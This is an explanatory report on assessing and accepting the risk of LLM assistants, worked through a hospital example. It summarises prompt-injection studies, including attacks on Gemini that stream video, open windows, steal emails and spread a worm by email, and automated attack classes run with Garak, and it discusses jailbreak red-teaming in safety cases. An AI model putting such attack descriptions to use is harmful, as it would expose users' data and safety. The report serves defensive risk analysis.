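| Impact | Financial loss | Daily operations | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Under $100 | Easy to reverse | Slight distress | Data that isn't sensitive |
| Moderate | Under $1,000 | Takes some effort to reverse | Serious distress or a small physical effect | The user's rough location |
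| Severe | Under $10,000 | Takes great effort to reverse | A physical effect that invites further harm, such as an open window | Important data, such as appointments |
| Critical | Over $10,000 | Loss of a capability, such as an account | A threat to life | Emails, passwords or live video |

They estimated likelihood by scoring six factors from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks, and averaging the scores. The factors are the equipment an attacker needs, the expertise an attacker needs, how often an opportunity arises, how much the attacker must know in advance, how long preparation takes and how much the victim has to do. An average below 0.6 means "very unlikely". The higher bands start at 0.6 ("unlikely"), 1.2 ("moderately likely"), 1.8 ("likely") and 2.4 ("very likely").

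Most of the attacks needed only a laptop, the skills of a computer science graduate, the victim's email address and less than a day's work. They could happen at any time and required only an ordinary question from the user. On the paper's scales, these six factors average (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.5, or "very likely". A matrix combines likelihood and impact into one rating. For example, a very likely attack with critical impact is a critical risk, while an unlikely one with the same impact is a medium risk.

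| Risk rating | Scenarios before mitigation | Scenarios after the proposed mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 4 | 0 |
| Very high | 2 | 0 |
| High | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | 3 | 6 |
| Low | 1 | 4 |
| Very low | 0 | 4 |

The four critical risks were video streaming, opened windows, stolen emails and a worm that would spread by email. The paper reports that 73% of the risks were rated high or worse, but its own counts give 10 of 14, or 71%.

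The lower ratings assume five defences. The assistant would keep its agents' contexts separate, check inputs and outputs against fixed rules, and ask the user to confirm actions that involve outside data. It would also limit chains of tool calls and compare its planned actions with those it would have taken without the outside data.

Nassi and colleagues changed the scores by estimate, without building this combination and attacking it again. They judged that an attacker would now need AI expertise, a cluster of processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months. The new average is (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) ÷ 6 = 1.17, which counts as "unlikely". After the researchers' report, Google deployed defences including more confirmations, stricter handling of links and classifiers that detect injections. These only partly overlap with the proposed set, so the lower ratings don't describe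 Gemini as Google now runs it.

The result is also very close to a boundary. If any one of the six factors were a point higher, for instance because the attacker needed less than a month to prepare, the average would be 1.33, all the attacks would become "moderately likely", and the six medium risks would be high again.

One skilled attacker could cause a much larger change by publishing a method that works. Anyone who copied it would not need months of preparation or a cluster of processors, so the average could return to about 2.5. The assumed scores describe the first person to defeat the defences, but most later attackers would have an easier job.

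Averaging the factors is also a problem because an easy step can compensate for an impossible one. For example, an attack might score 0 on knowledge because it requires the assistant's secret source code, but 3 on every other factor. Its average would be 2.5, or "very likely", even if nobody outside the provider could carry it out.

The likelihood score mostly measures how easy an attack is. Nassi and colleagues discuss possible attackers, such as burglars and jealous partners, but the score doesn't account for their motives or numbers. NIST separates the chance that someone attempts an attack from the chance that the attempt succeeds, and the method estimates only the second. A "very likely" rating for opened windows therefore doesn't mean that many users will find their windows open. Most users probably don't have windows that Gemini can control.

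The ratings are still useful for comparing attacks on the same assistant. They show that access to email and cameras deserves attention before access to a boiler. A hospital could use the method, but it would need its own impact scale, since a loss of $10,001 and a loss of $10 million both count as critical on this scale.

### Turning attack results into money

A hospital board may find it hard to weigh a "medium" risk against the price of a filter. Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025) express both in dollars in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*. They built a small question-answering service on a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters and gave it 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers to search. They then attacked it with Garak, a program that automatically sends known types of attack.

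The attacks fell into five classes: attempts to obtain personal data, instructions hidden in retrieved text, injections placed directly in the prompt, the use of a second model to provoke harmful output, and attempts to make the service repeat the attacker's text.

Moulton and colleagues repeated the attacks with each of three controls. Access control kept the model from retrieving the personal data. Redaction removed names and numbers from retrieved text before the text reached the model. An output filter, NeMo Guardrails, checked each answer against a set of rules.

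They estimated the chance of success with Laplace's rule of succession. If *s* of *n* attacks succeed, the estimate is

*P* = (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

Without controls, all 50 attempts to obtain personal data succeeded, so the estimated probability of success is 51 ÷ 52, or 98%. With access control, none succeeded, so the estimate is 1 ÷ 52, or 1.9%. Under this rule, the estimate stays above zero even when no attack succeeds in a short test.

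For each class of attack, they also chose a lowest, a most likely and a highest loss, based on IBM's 2024 report on data breaches. For personal data, these were $5,000, $50,000 and $500,000. They then simulated 10,000 attacks, drawing at random whether each one succeeded and, if so, how much it cost. Values near the most likely loss were drawn most often.

The average loss can be calculated without a simulation. The mean of a triangular distribution is the sum of its three values divided by three, so a leak of personal data costs $185,000 on average. Multiplying by 98% gives about $181,400, close to the simulated $181,223. The simulation is more useful for showing how often losses would be far above average.

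The last step compares the reduction in expected loss with the price of the control:

Return on control = (expected loss without the control − expected loss with it) ÷ cost of the control

| | No control | Access control | Redaction | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data obtained (50 attempts) | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Instructions in retrieved text (160) | 160 | 18 | 160 | 160 |
| Direct prompt injection (500) | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
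| Repeating the attacker's text (180) | 138 | 146 | 138 | 143 |
| Provoked harmful output (25) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total expected loss | $313,712 | $18,966 | $134,425 | $312,256 |
| Return on control | | 9.83 | 5.97 | 0.05 |

By these figures, each dollar spent on access control prevents almost $10 of losses, while a dollar spent on the output filter prevents five cents. But these returns depend on several assumptions that a hospital would have to replace.

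The most important assumption is about how often attacks happen. The total expected loss covers one attack of each class, but the $30,000 cost of a control is annual, so the published returns are correct only if each class of attack happens exactly once a year. The return on access control would be 98 with ten attacks of each class a year, but only 0.98 with one every ten years, in which case the control would cost slightly more than it saved.

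The baseline is also unusually weak. A model with 1.5 billion parameters is very small by current standards, and three of the five classes of attack succeeded every time. If 1% of attempts to obtain personal data from a better-protected assistant succeeded, the expected loss per attempt would be $1,850. With one attempt a year, even a perfect control would return only six cents per dollar spent.

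Moulton and colleagues gave every control the same price so that the returns would reflect only differences in protection. As a result, ranking the controls by return is the same as ranking them by loss prevented. Access control often takes more work than redaction because someone has to maintain the permissions. If access control cost more than about $49,000 and redaction still cost $30,000, redaction would have the better return.

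The test also favoured access control. It simulated the control by making the personal data unreachable, as if every request came from someone without permission. A real hospital has to let its nurses read records, and an attack like EchoLeak works through a user who has permission. It is unclear why hiding the data stopped all 500 direct injections. The paper describes access control in general as rejecting unauthorised requests, which could explain the result, but the experiment modelled only the data being unreachable.

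Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. Under access control, harmful output rose from one case to two in 25 attempts, which gave the control a slightly negative return for that class. When a test finds no failures, the estimated remaining loss depends largely on the number of attempts. No personal data leaked in 50 attempts with redaction, yet the method still gives an expected loss of $3,685. With 500 attempts and no leaks, that figure would have been about $370.

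These problems affect the dollar amounts much more than the main comparison. The output filter let almost everything through, so it would be a poor purchase at nearly any attack rate. But that result applies to the rules Moulton and colleagues wrote for the filter, and another configuration might do better.

### An estimate for the hospital

Neither method estimates how often someone will attack, but the hospital still needs an estimate. In the following example, any figure without a named source is invented.

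The hazard is that a hostile message leads to a harmful reply or prescription. The expected number of harmful events a year, *H*, is

*H* = *a* × *p* × *u*

In the earlier formula for expected loss, *a* is the number of attempts a year, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *u* is the share of bad results that staff miss. The hospital expects 10 hostile messages a year. Its 300 test attacks all failed, so it uses the rule of three to set an upper bound of 1% for *p*. It assumes that staff miss 10% of bad results. This gives 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01 harmful events a year, or one every 100 years.

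Now suppose one person with a grudge sends 500 messages in a year, while the assistant, the tests and the staff stay the same. The estimate becomes 500 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.5 harmful events, and the chance of at least one that year is about 39%.

The other assumptions matter too, but less:

| What changes | New value | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 0.01 |
| Laplace's estimate replaces the upper bound on success | 0.33% | 0.003 |
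| Staff miss as much as the clinicians in the Kenyan study | 58% | 0.058 |
| One persistent attacker replaces the 10 messages | 500 messages | 0.5 |

Changing the statistic divides the result by three, using the Kenyan figure multiplies it by about six, and assuming a persistent attacker multiplies it by 50. Sending 3,000 more test messages would improve the estimate of *p*, but it wouldn't help determine whether somebody holds a grudge against the hospital.

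The figure of 0.5 isn't a worst case either, since a persistent attacker can adapt his messages. The hospital can't predict how many he will send, but it can limit the number. If it accepted at most 20 messages a year from anyone whose identity it hadn't verified, one attacker with one account could cause an expected 0.02 harmful events instead of 0.5.

The estimate also leaves out ordinary mistakes. In the hospital's invented tests, the assistant omitted an urgent symptom from four of 200 drafts when nobody was attacking it. If 1,000 patients a year report such a symptom and the nurse misses 10% of the omissions, 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 2 patients a year will receive a reply that doesn't address the symptom. Many of them will write again or get better, so these events may be less serious than a wrong prescription, but they would happen four times as often as the events the persistent attacker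 would cause.

### Removing the prescribing tool

The hospital is now considering a version of the assistant that only drafts replies, while staff enter repeat prescriptions by hand. An injection should then do less damage.

Suppose 80% of the harmful events come through the prescription queue and 20% through misleading replies. Without the tool, the estimate falls from 0.01 to 0.002 events a year for the 10 messages and from 0.5 to 0.1 for the persistent attacker.

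Those reductions hold only if attackers who wanted to misuse the queue give up. If they all try to corrupt replies instead, and succeed as often, the number of harmful events doesn't fall. The events would probably be less severe, because a patient who reads bad advice still has to act on it, whereas the pharmacy hands over a wrong prescription as if a doctor had chosen it. The hospital should therefore re-estimate both severity and frequency.

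Staff also make mistakes when they enter prescriptions. Suppose they enter 20,000 a year and one in 100,000 leads to harm that the tool would have avoided. Removing the tool then adds 0.2 harmful events a year. If attackers do give up, removing it also prevents 0.008 events a year at 10 hostile messages a year, or 0.4 at 500, so removal is safer only at the higher number.

### The objection of false precision

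The hospital guessed one of the three inputs behind a figure such as 0.01 harmful events a year, and assumed another. Someone who sees only the result may mistake it for a measurement and believe the hospital has shown its assistant to be safe for a century. The team can also get almost any answer it wants through its choice of the number of attackers, and nobody can prove that choice wrong in advance.

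More sophisticated calculations don't remove this problem. Quinn and colleagues cover several ways of estimating likelihood and impact, including three-point estimates, Monte Carlo simulation and Bayesian analysis. Suppose the hospital estimates that it will receive between 0 and 500 hostile messages a year, most likely 10, and uses a triangular distribution. The mean is (0 + 10 + 500) ÷ 3 = 170, 17 times the most likely value. Simulating ten thousand years would produce a smooth curve, but its average would still depend almost entirely on the guess of 500.

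Using words instead of numbers mostly hides the guess. In the Gemini ratings, one point on one factor separated "unlikely" from "moderately likely", and a reader who saw only the words couldn't tell how close the result was. Given a figure like 0.01, a critic can at least ask where the 10 messages came from and redo the calculation.

Giving a range is more honest than giving a single number. An estimate of "between 0.01 and 0.5 harmful events a year, depending mainly on whether someone targets us" shows a manager what the hospital knows and what it doesn't. The actual rate could still fall outside the range, which covers only the scenarios the team considered.

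A comparison between two designs can be more reliable than a risk estimate for either one, because the unknown number of attackers sometimes cancels out. If a second check halves the share of bad results that staff miss, it halves the expected harm whether attackers send 10 messages or 500. The hospital can conclude that the check helps without knowing how many attackers there are, but it would need a rough idea of the number to decide whether the check is worth its cost.

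The hospital's comparison of the versions with and without the prescribing tool depends on the number of hostile messages a year, *a*, because removing the tool adds mistakes that have nothing to do with attackers. Removing it prevents *a* × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.8 harmful events a year and adds 0.2, so it reduces the total only if *a* is above 250. The team therefore has to judge whether 250 hostile messages a year is plausible, and whether a limit on unverified senders could keep the number below that, but it doesn't have to predict the exact number.

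If reasonable estimates of the number of attackers fall on both sides of 250, the calculation hasn't settled the choice. The hospital might then look for a design that does well in both cases, such as keeping the tool but blocking any drug that a clinician has marked as stopped. Whoever decides whether to accept the remaining risk should see the result alongside the assumed number of attackers and the number at which the recommendation would change.

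## Who accepts the remaining risk, and on what grounds

The hospital's team has estimated how many patients its assistant might harm in a year, and someone has to decide whether to use it anyway. A risk is acceptable if the responsible person or body has good reason to take it for a stated use. People disagree about what counts as a good reason, and the patients who would be harmed usually have no part in the decision.

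### Three tests

An organisation can accept a risk if it stays below a numerical limit set in advance. Another test is whether the organisation has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable. British courts have applied this test strictly since *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a death in a coal mine. An employer may leave out a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The organisation can also compare the new service with the one it replaces and accept the risk if the new one does less harm.

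Suppose the hospital's board sets a limit of 0.1 harmful prescriptions a year, or one every ten years. The other numbers in the table follow from the invented estimates for the hospital's prescribing tool.

| | Harmful prescriptions a year | Limit of 0.1 | As far as reasonably practicable | Safer than entry by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff enter prescriptions by hand | 0.2 | Fails | Fails if the assistant is an affordable way to prevent the errors | (Baseline) |
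| Assistant, 10 hostile messages a year | 0.008 | Passes | Fails while a cheap safeguard is missing | Passes |
| Assistant, 500 hostile messages a year | 0.4 | Fails | Fails while a cheap safeguard is missing | Fails |

The missing safeguard might be a check that blocks any drug a clinician has marked as stopped. If it would prevent half of the harmful prescriptions and the hospital values preventing one at $1 million, then with 10 hostile messages a year the check would prevent an expected 0.004 harmful prescriptions a year, which is worth $4,000. The hospital would have to install it at $1,000 a year but could probably leave it out at $100,000. With 500 hostile messages a year, the same check is worth $200,000 a year, and the hospital would have to install it even at $100,000.

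The hospital's existing service does not meet the fixed limit. The limit may be unrealistic, or nobody may have looked closely at manual entry before. Comparing the assistant with the existing service can be too lenient, because a hospital with an error-prone service could use the comparison to justify an error-prone assistant.

The hospital estimated that, with the assistant, two patients a year would get a reply that doesn't address an urgent symptom. Like most hospitals, it doesn't know how many urgent symptoms its nurses overlook when they write replies themselves, so it can't compare the two. It could find out by having clinicians reread 1,000 old messages and the replies to them. Even if the assistant reduces the total number of overlooked symptoms, some patients could be worse off. For example, patients who write in a second language may be at greater risk if the symptom search recognises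 "dizzy" but not clumsier descriptions.

A board could reasonably use the fixed limit to rule out the worst designs and the comparison to check that the limit is realistic. It should then keep adding safeguards until the next one costs far too much. These steps don't make the limit legitimate to patients. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023) argues that such judgements need civic legitimacy, with detailed guidance or involvement from regulators and meaningful input from the people affected. A hospital could start by showing its limit to a patients' panel before it buys anything.

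### What the EU's AI Act requires

Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that puts a finished AI system on the market. For the hospital's assistant, that would normally be the developer. The "deployer" is the operator.

The European Commission's *Article 9*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, requires the maker of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life and to reduce them through design "in as far as technically feasible". It also requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The Article doesn't specify who judges this or set a numerical limit. The maker must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, but has considerable freedom in choosing the thresholds.

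These duties cover only risks that the maker can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The maker must consider the training and knowledge it can expect of the hospital's staff, but it can't do much about understaffing on a ward.

The European Commission's *Article 26* (May 2026 wording) requires the hospital to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people, it must suspend that use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. The Article doesn't require the hospital to judge for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

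The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. An assistant that only tidies letters may never fall into either group, but one that queues prescriptions could count as part of a medical device, depending on its maker's intended use.

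A system already in use by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private hospital that installed a high-risk assistant in spring 2028 and never changed the assistant's design could therefore remain exempt indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to change a system's use, outputs or performance. Its April 2026 wording lists poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err, among other attacks. It doesn't name prompt injection, but a hidden instruction in a referral letter seems to fit. A nurse who jailbreaks the assistant is an authorised user, so her case fits better under Article 9, which covers reasonably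 foreseeable misuse.

Neither Article defines how much resistance is enough. The legislators came closer in the Omnibus's new ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. According to the explanatory text, a provider's safeguards must keep up with the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce such output. They must also account for foreseeable workarounds that need no significant technical modification. That would cover many typed jailbreaks, but the standard applies only to this ban, so it doesn't help a hospital decide what rate of invented doses is acceptable.

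### Devices, health services and industrial plants

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, lets the manufacturer decide how much risk is acceptable but requires it to write down its criteria before evaluating the risks. If a residual risk fails the criteria and further reduction isn't practicable, the manufacturer may assess whether the medical benefit outweighs it. The 2019 edition covers data and system security, but its method is general and doesn't specify how to test a language model.

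In England, the NHS standard DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that uses it. Under the 2018 versions, each must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case. The hospital starts from the manufacturer's safety case but must reach its own conclusion about safety on its wards. These standards cover harm to patients from any cause but aren't security standards, so a team could follow them faithfully without ever considering a malicious letter.

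In April 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which directed US federal agencies to apply minimum risk management practices to "high-impact AI". Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* lists patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment among the high-impact uses. The practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal, according to AI for Lawyers' *A New Playbook for Federal AI Risk and Regulation*. An agency that can't meet these requirements has to suspend the use.

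Winston & Strawn's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* explains that an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or impede critical operations, and can exempt small, temporary pilots. With a waiver, there is at least an identifiable official who accepted the risk. The White House memorandum binds federal agencies, so it would cover a veterans' hospital but not a private one.

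For operators such as water companies, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published non-binding principles in December 2025 on using AI in operational technology, meaning the computers that control pumps, turbines and other physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks, check that a task needs AI at all, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safes.

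| Rules | Who has to act | How they treat remaining risk | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | The maker of a high-risk system | Must be judged acceptable | Covered, without a required level of resistance |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The operator | Suspend use if it may endanger people | No separate duty |
| ISO 14971 | The device manufacturer | The manufacturer's own criteria, then benefits | Covered through data and system security |
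| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | The manufacturer and the health organisation | Each writes a safety case | Only as one possible cause of harm |
| OMB M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Suspend use if minimum practices fail | Not among the main practices listed |
| CISA and partners' principles | Operators of industrial equipment, voluntarily | The operator weighs risk against need | Central |

### Responsibility without access

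If the assistant injures a patient, people will first ask the hospital to explain why. The hospital chose the tool, set its permissions and employed the clinician who approved the prescription. But it didn't train the model, can't examine it, and may not know that it recently changed.

Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations, including the AI Act, and found that none requires providers to let customers verify which model processed a request. A hospital can therefore follow every instruction and still be unable to prove which model wrote a particular draft.

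An operator can also take on the maker's duties unintentionally. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*, a hospital that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or makes a substantial modification to one, becomes its provider under the Act. What counts as "substantial" was still uncertain in June 2026, when CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) described the EU's guidelines on the subject as unfinished. Before connecting a new prescribing tool, a hospital should agree in writing with the developer on who will be responsible for the changed system.

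System cards, contracts and outside tests each supply part of the missing evidence.

A system card, the provider's report on its tests of a model, can show how often known attacks succeeded. But the provider chose the tests, and they cover the model rather than the hospital's assistant. Some of the defences it mentions may also have had little testing in real use. Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, researchers had evaluated only 15 on a real commercial service. Zhou and colleagues also advise that any claim of protection state which parts of the service it covers, since a guarantee for one part can fail when that part is combined with another.

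A contract can give the hospital access that the law doesn't. According to the National Law Review, US agencies' AI contracts must let the agencies regularly monitor and evaluate a system's performance and risks. A hospital could ask for the same, along with permission to run attacks on the system, notice before the model changes, and a record of the model version and settings behind each reply. A small hospital may not get all of this from a large provider, although 40 hospitals that use the same developer could ask together. If a patient is injured, the contract mostly determines who pays.

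Outside tests are harder for a provider to shape in its favour. Maple and colleagues keep their exact jailbreak prompts secret, partly so that companies can't train models to pass the test, but they let authorised auditors examine the evidence. However, a hospital can't draw direct conclusions about a closed model from their results.

### A published safety case

A safety case brings the evidence that a system is safe together in one argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the British Ministry of Defence's definition, which requires the argument to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A safety case for a model in general therefore can't serve as the safety case for a hospital's assistant that uses the model.

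*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary provider whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The provider wants to show that its safeguards keep this risk below a threshold. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt to cause such harm as more than two weeks of work.

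| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The model raises the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one known route | Experts' reading of capability tests |
| The provider will correct the deployment within a month of seeing the risk approach the threshold | The provider's own policy |
| The tests overstate the risk a month ahead, if they are wrong at all | A well-paid red team and expert judgement |
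| The forecast risk is below the threshold now | The tests and a model of attackers' behaviour |
| The safeguards will stay in place or improve | The provider's own policy, and the lack of outsiders likely to remove them |

If all five claims are true, the risk stays below the threshold.

A red team, meaning people paid to attack the system, measures how long it takes to get harmful requests past the safeguards. The provider then converts the lost time into risk:

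*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

*a* is the expected number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The provider calculates *R* with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds. (In the second calculation, the paper prints the success curve for an unprotected assistant, which must be a slip.)

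Suppose that ten people a year attempt an attack, that eight of them would work for at least 20 days, and that one of those eight would work for 60. With an unprotected model, each attacker who works for at least 20 days has a 10% chance of success and the others have none, so the expected number of successes is 0.8 a year. If getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days, only the attacker willing to work for 60 days has a chance, and the expected number falls to 0.1 a year. If 0.05 attempts a year would succeed without any assistant, the safeguarded assistant adds 0.05 successes a year.

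Clymer and colleagues also simulated the safeguards suddenly failing because someone finds a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers still needed time to finish their attacks, so a provider that reacted within one month would be fast enough. They stress that this is a toy model with very uncertain inputs.

For the hospital, the weakest part of the argument is the provider's promise to correct problems within a month. The evidence for it is the provider's own policy, and the hospital can't see whether the provider follows it. More importantly, a month is much too long. A single message containing a hidden instruction can make the assistant queue a wrong prescription, and the patient may take the drug that evening. At 20,000 prescriptions a year, the assistant would queue almost 1,700 prescriptions in that month.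 Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that take few requests, and they leave fast-moving threats to future work.

A faster response from the provider wouldn't solve this, because even a fix within a day would come after hundreds of messages. The hospital's safety case has to rest on protection that works before anyone knows about the attack. The hospital could claim that the application's code rejects any drug not on the patient's repeat list, that the clinician catches most of the remaining errors, and that today's model behaves like the one it tested. It can support the first claim by having someone inspect the code and the second with planted test cases. The third claim is the most fragile, because the provider can change how the model behaves without telling anyone.

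### When an approval lapses

The hospital approved a particular model with particular tools for a particular use. When any of these changes, the evidence may no longer apply.

| What happens | What the hospital should do again | Use in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| The provider releases a new model version | The full set of tests, with and without attacks | Keep the old version if the contract allows, otherwise approve every output by hand |
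| The developer adds a tool or data source | The list of hazards, then tests of every new route for an attack | Leave the new connection off |
| Someone publishes a jailbreak that may work | A test of that technique on the hospital's own copy | Depends on the worst thing the assistant could do |
| An incident or near miss occurs | The estimate of how much staff miss, and the safeguard that failed | Suspend the affected task |

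A hospital needn't suspend every use of an AI assistant when a jailbreak is published. If the jailbreak makes the model write malware, an assistant that only drafts replies to patients can probably keep running while the hospital tests it. If it makes models accept false drug doses, the hospital should turn off the prescription queue the same day. The repair may take a while. The British government's *AI Insights* warns that language models don't get the overnight patches that people expect from other software, although a provider can update its filters sooner than the model.

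The hospital can look for unannounced changes to the model by sending the assistant 50 invented messages every night, each with an urgent symptom. If the assistant normally omits the symptom in 2% of drafts, about one draft a night will fail. The hospital could investigate whenever four or more fail. If the drafts are independent, this threshold would cause a false alarm about once every eight weeks. If the omission rate rose to 10%, the test would have a 75% chance of raising the alarm on the first night. A rise to only 4% would take about a week to detect on average.

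Nightly tests can't detect weaknesses they don't cover, so the approval should also expire on a fixed date. A year may be reasonable for a drafting assistant but too long for one that queues prescriptions. The approval should name the person who gave it, preferably not the manager whose budget depends on the assistant. It should also name someone who may switch the assistant off at any hour without asking anyone.

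### If the service stops

The hospital may lose access to the assistant without choosing to, as Fable 5's customers did in June 2026. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways for makers to achieve robustness, but these plans can't supply the nurses who will have to answer the messages instead.

Suppose the hospital receives 300 messages a day, and a nurse needs two minutes to check a draft or six to write a reply herself. The work takes 10 hours of staff time a day with the assistant and 30 without it. If the hospital has cut staff to match the shorter time, it will be 20 hours short on the first day without the assistant and will have 200 unanswered messages by the evening, one of which may describe chest pain.

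The hospital therefore needs a way to prioritise work without the model. The search for warning symptoms is ordinary code and can keep running on the hospital's own computers, so staff can first answer the messages it flags, then skim the rest for anything it missed. Questions about parking can wait. Staff can go back to entering repeat prescriptions by hand, with a higher rate of ordinary errors, provided that some of them still have the logins and know the procedure.

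A hospital that wants to switch to another provider's model when the first one fails has to test the replacement and get it approved beforehand, then repeat the tests whenever either model changes. For many small hospitals, it would be cheaper to practise working by hand for one afternoon every few months. The exercise would also show how many messages the staff can answer in a day.
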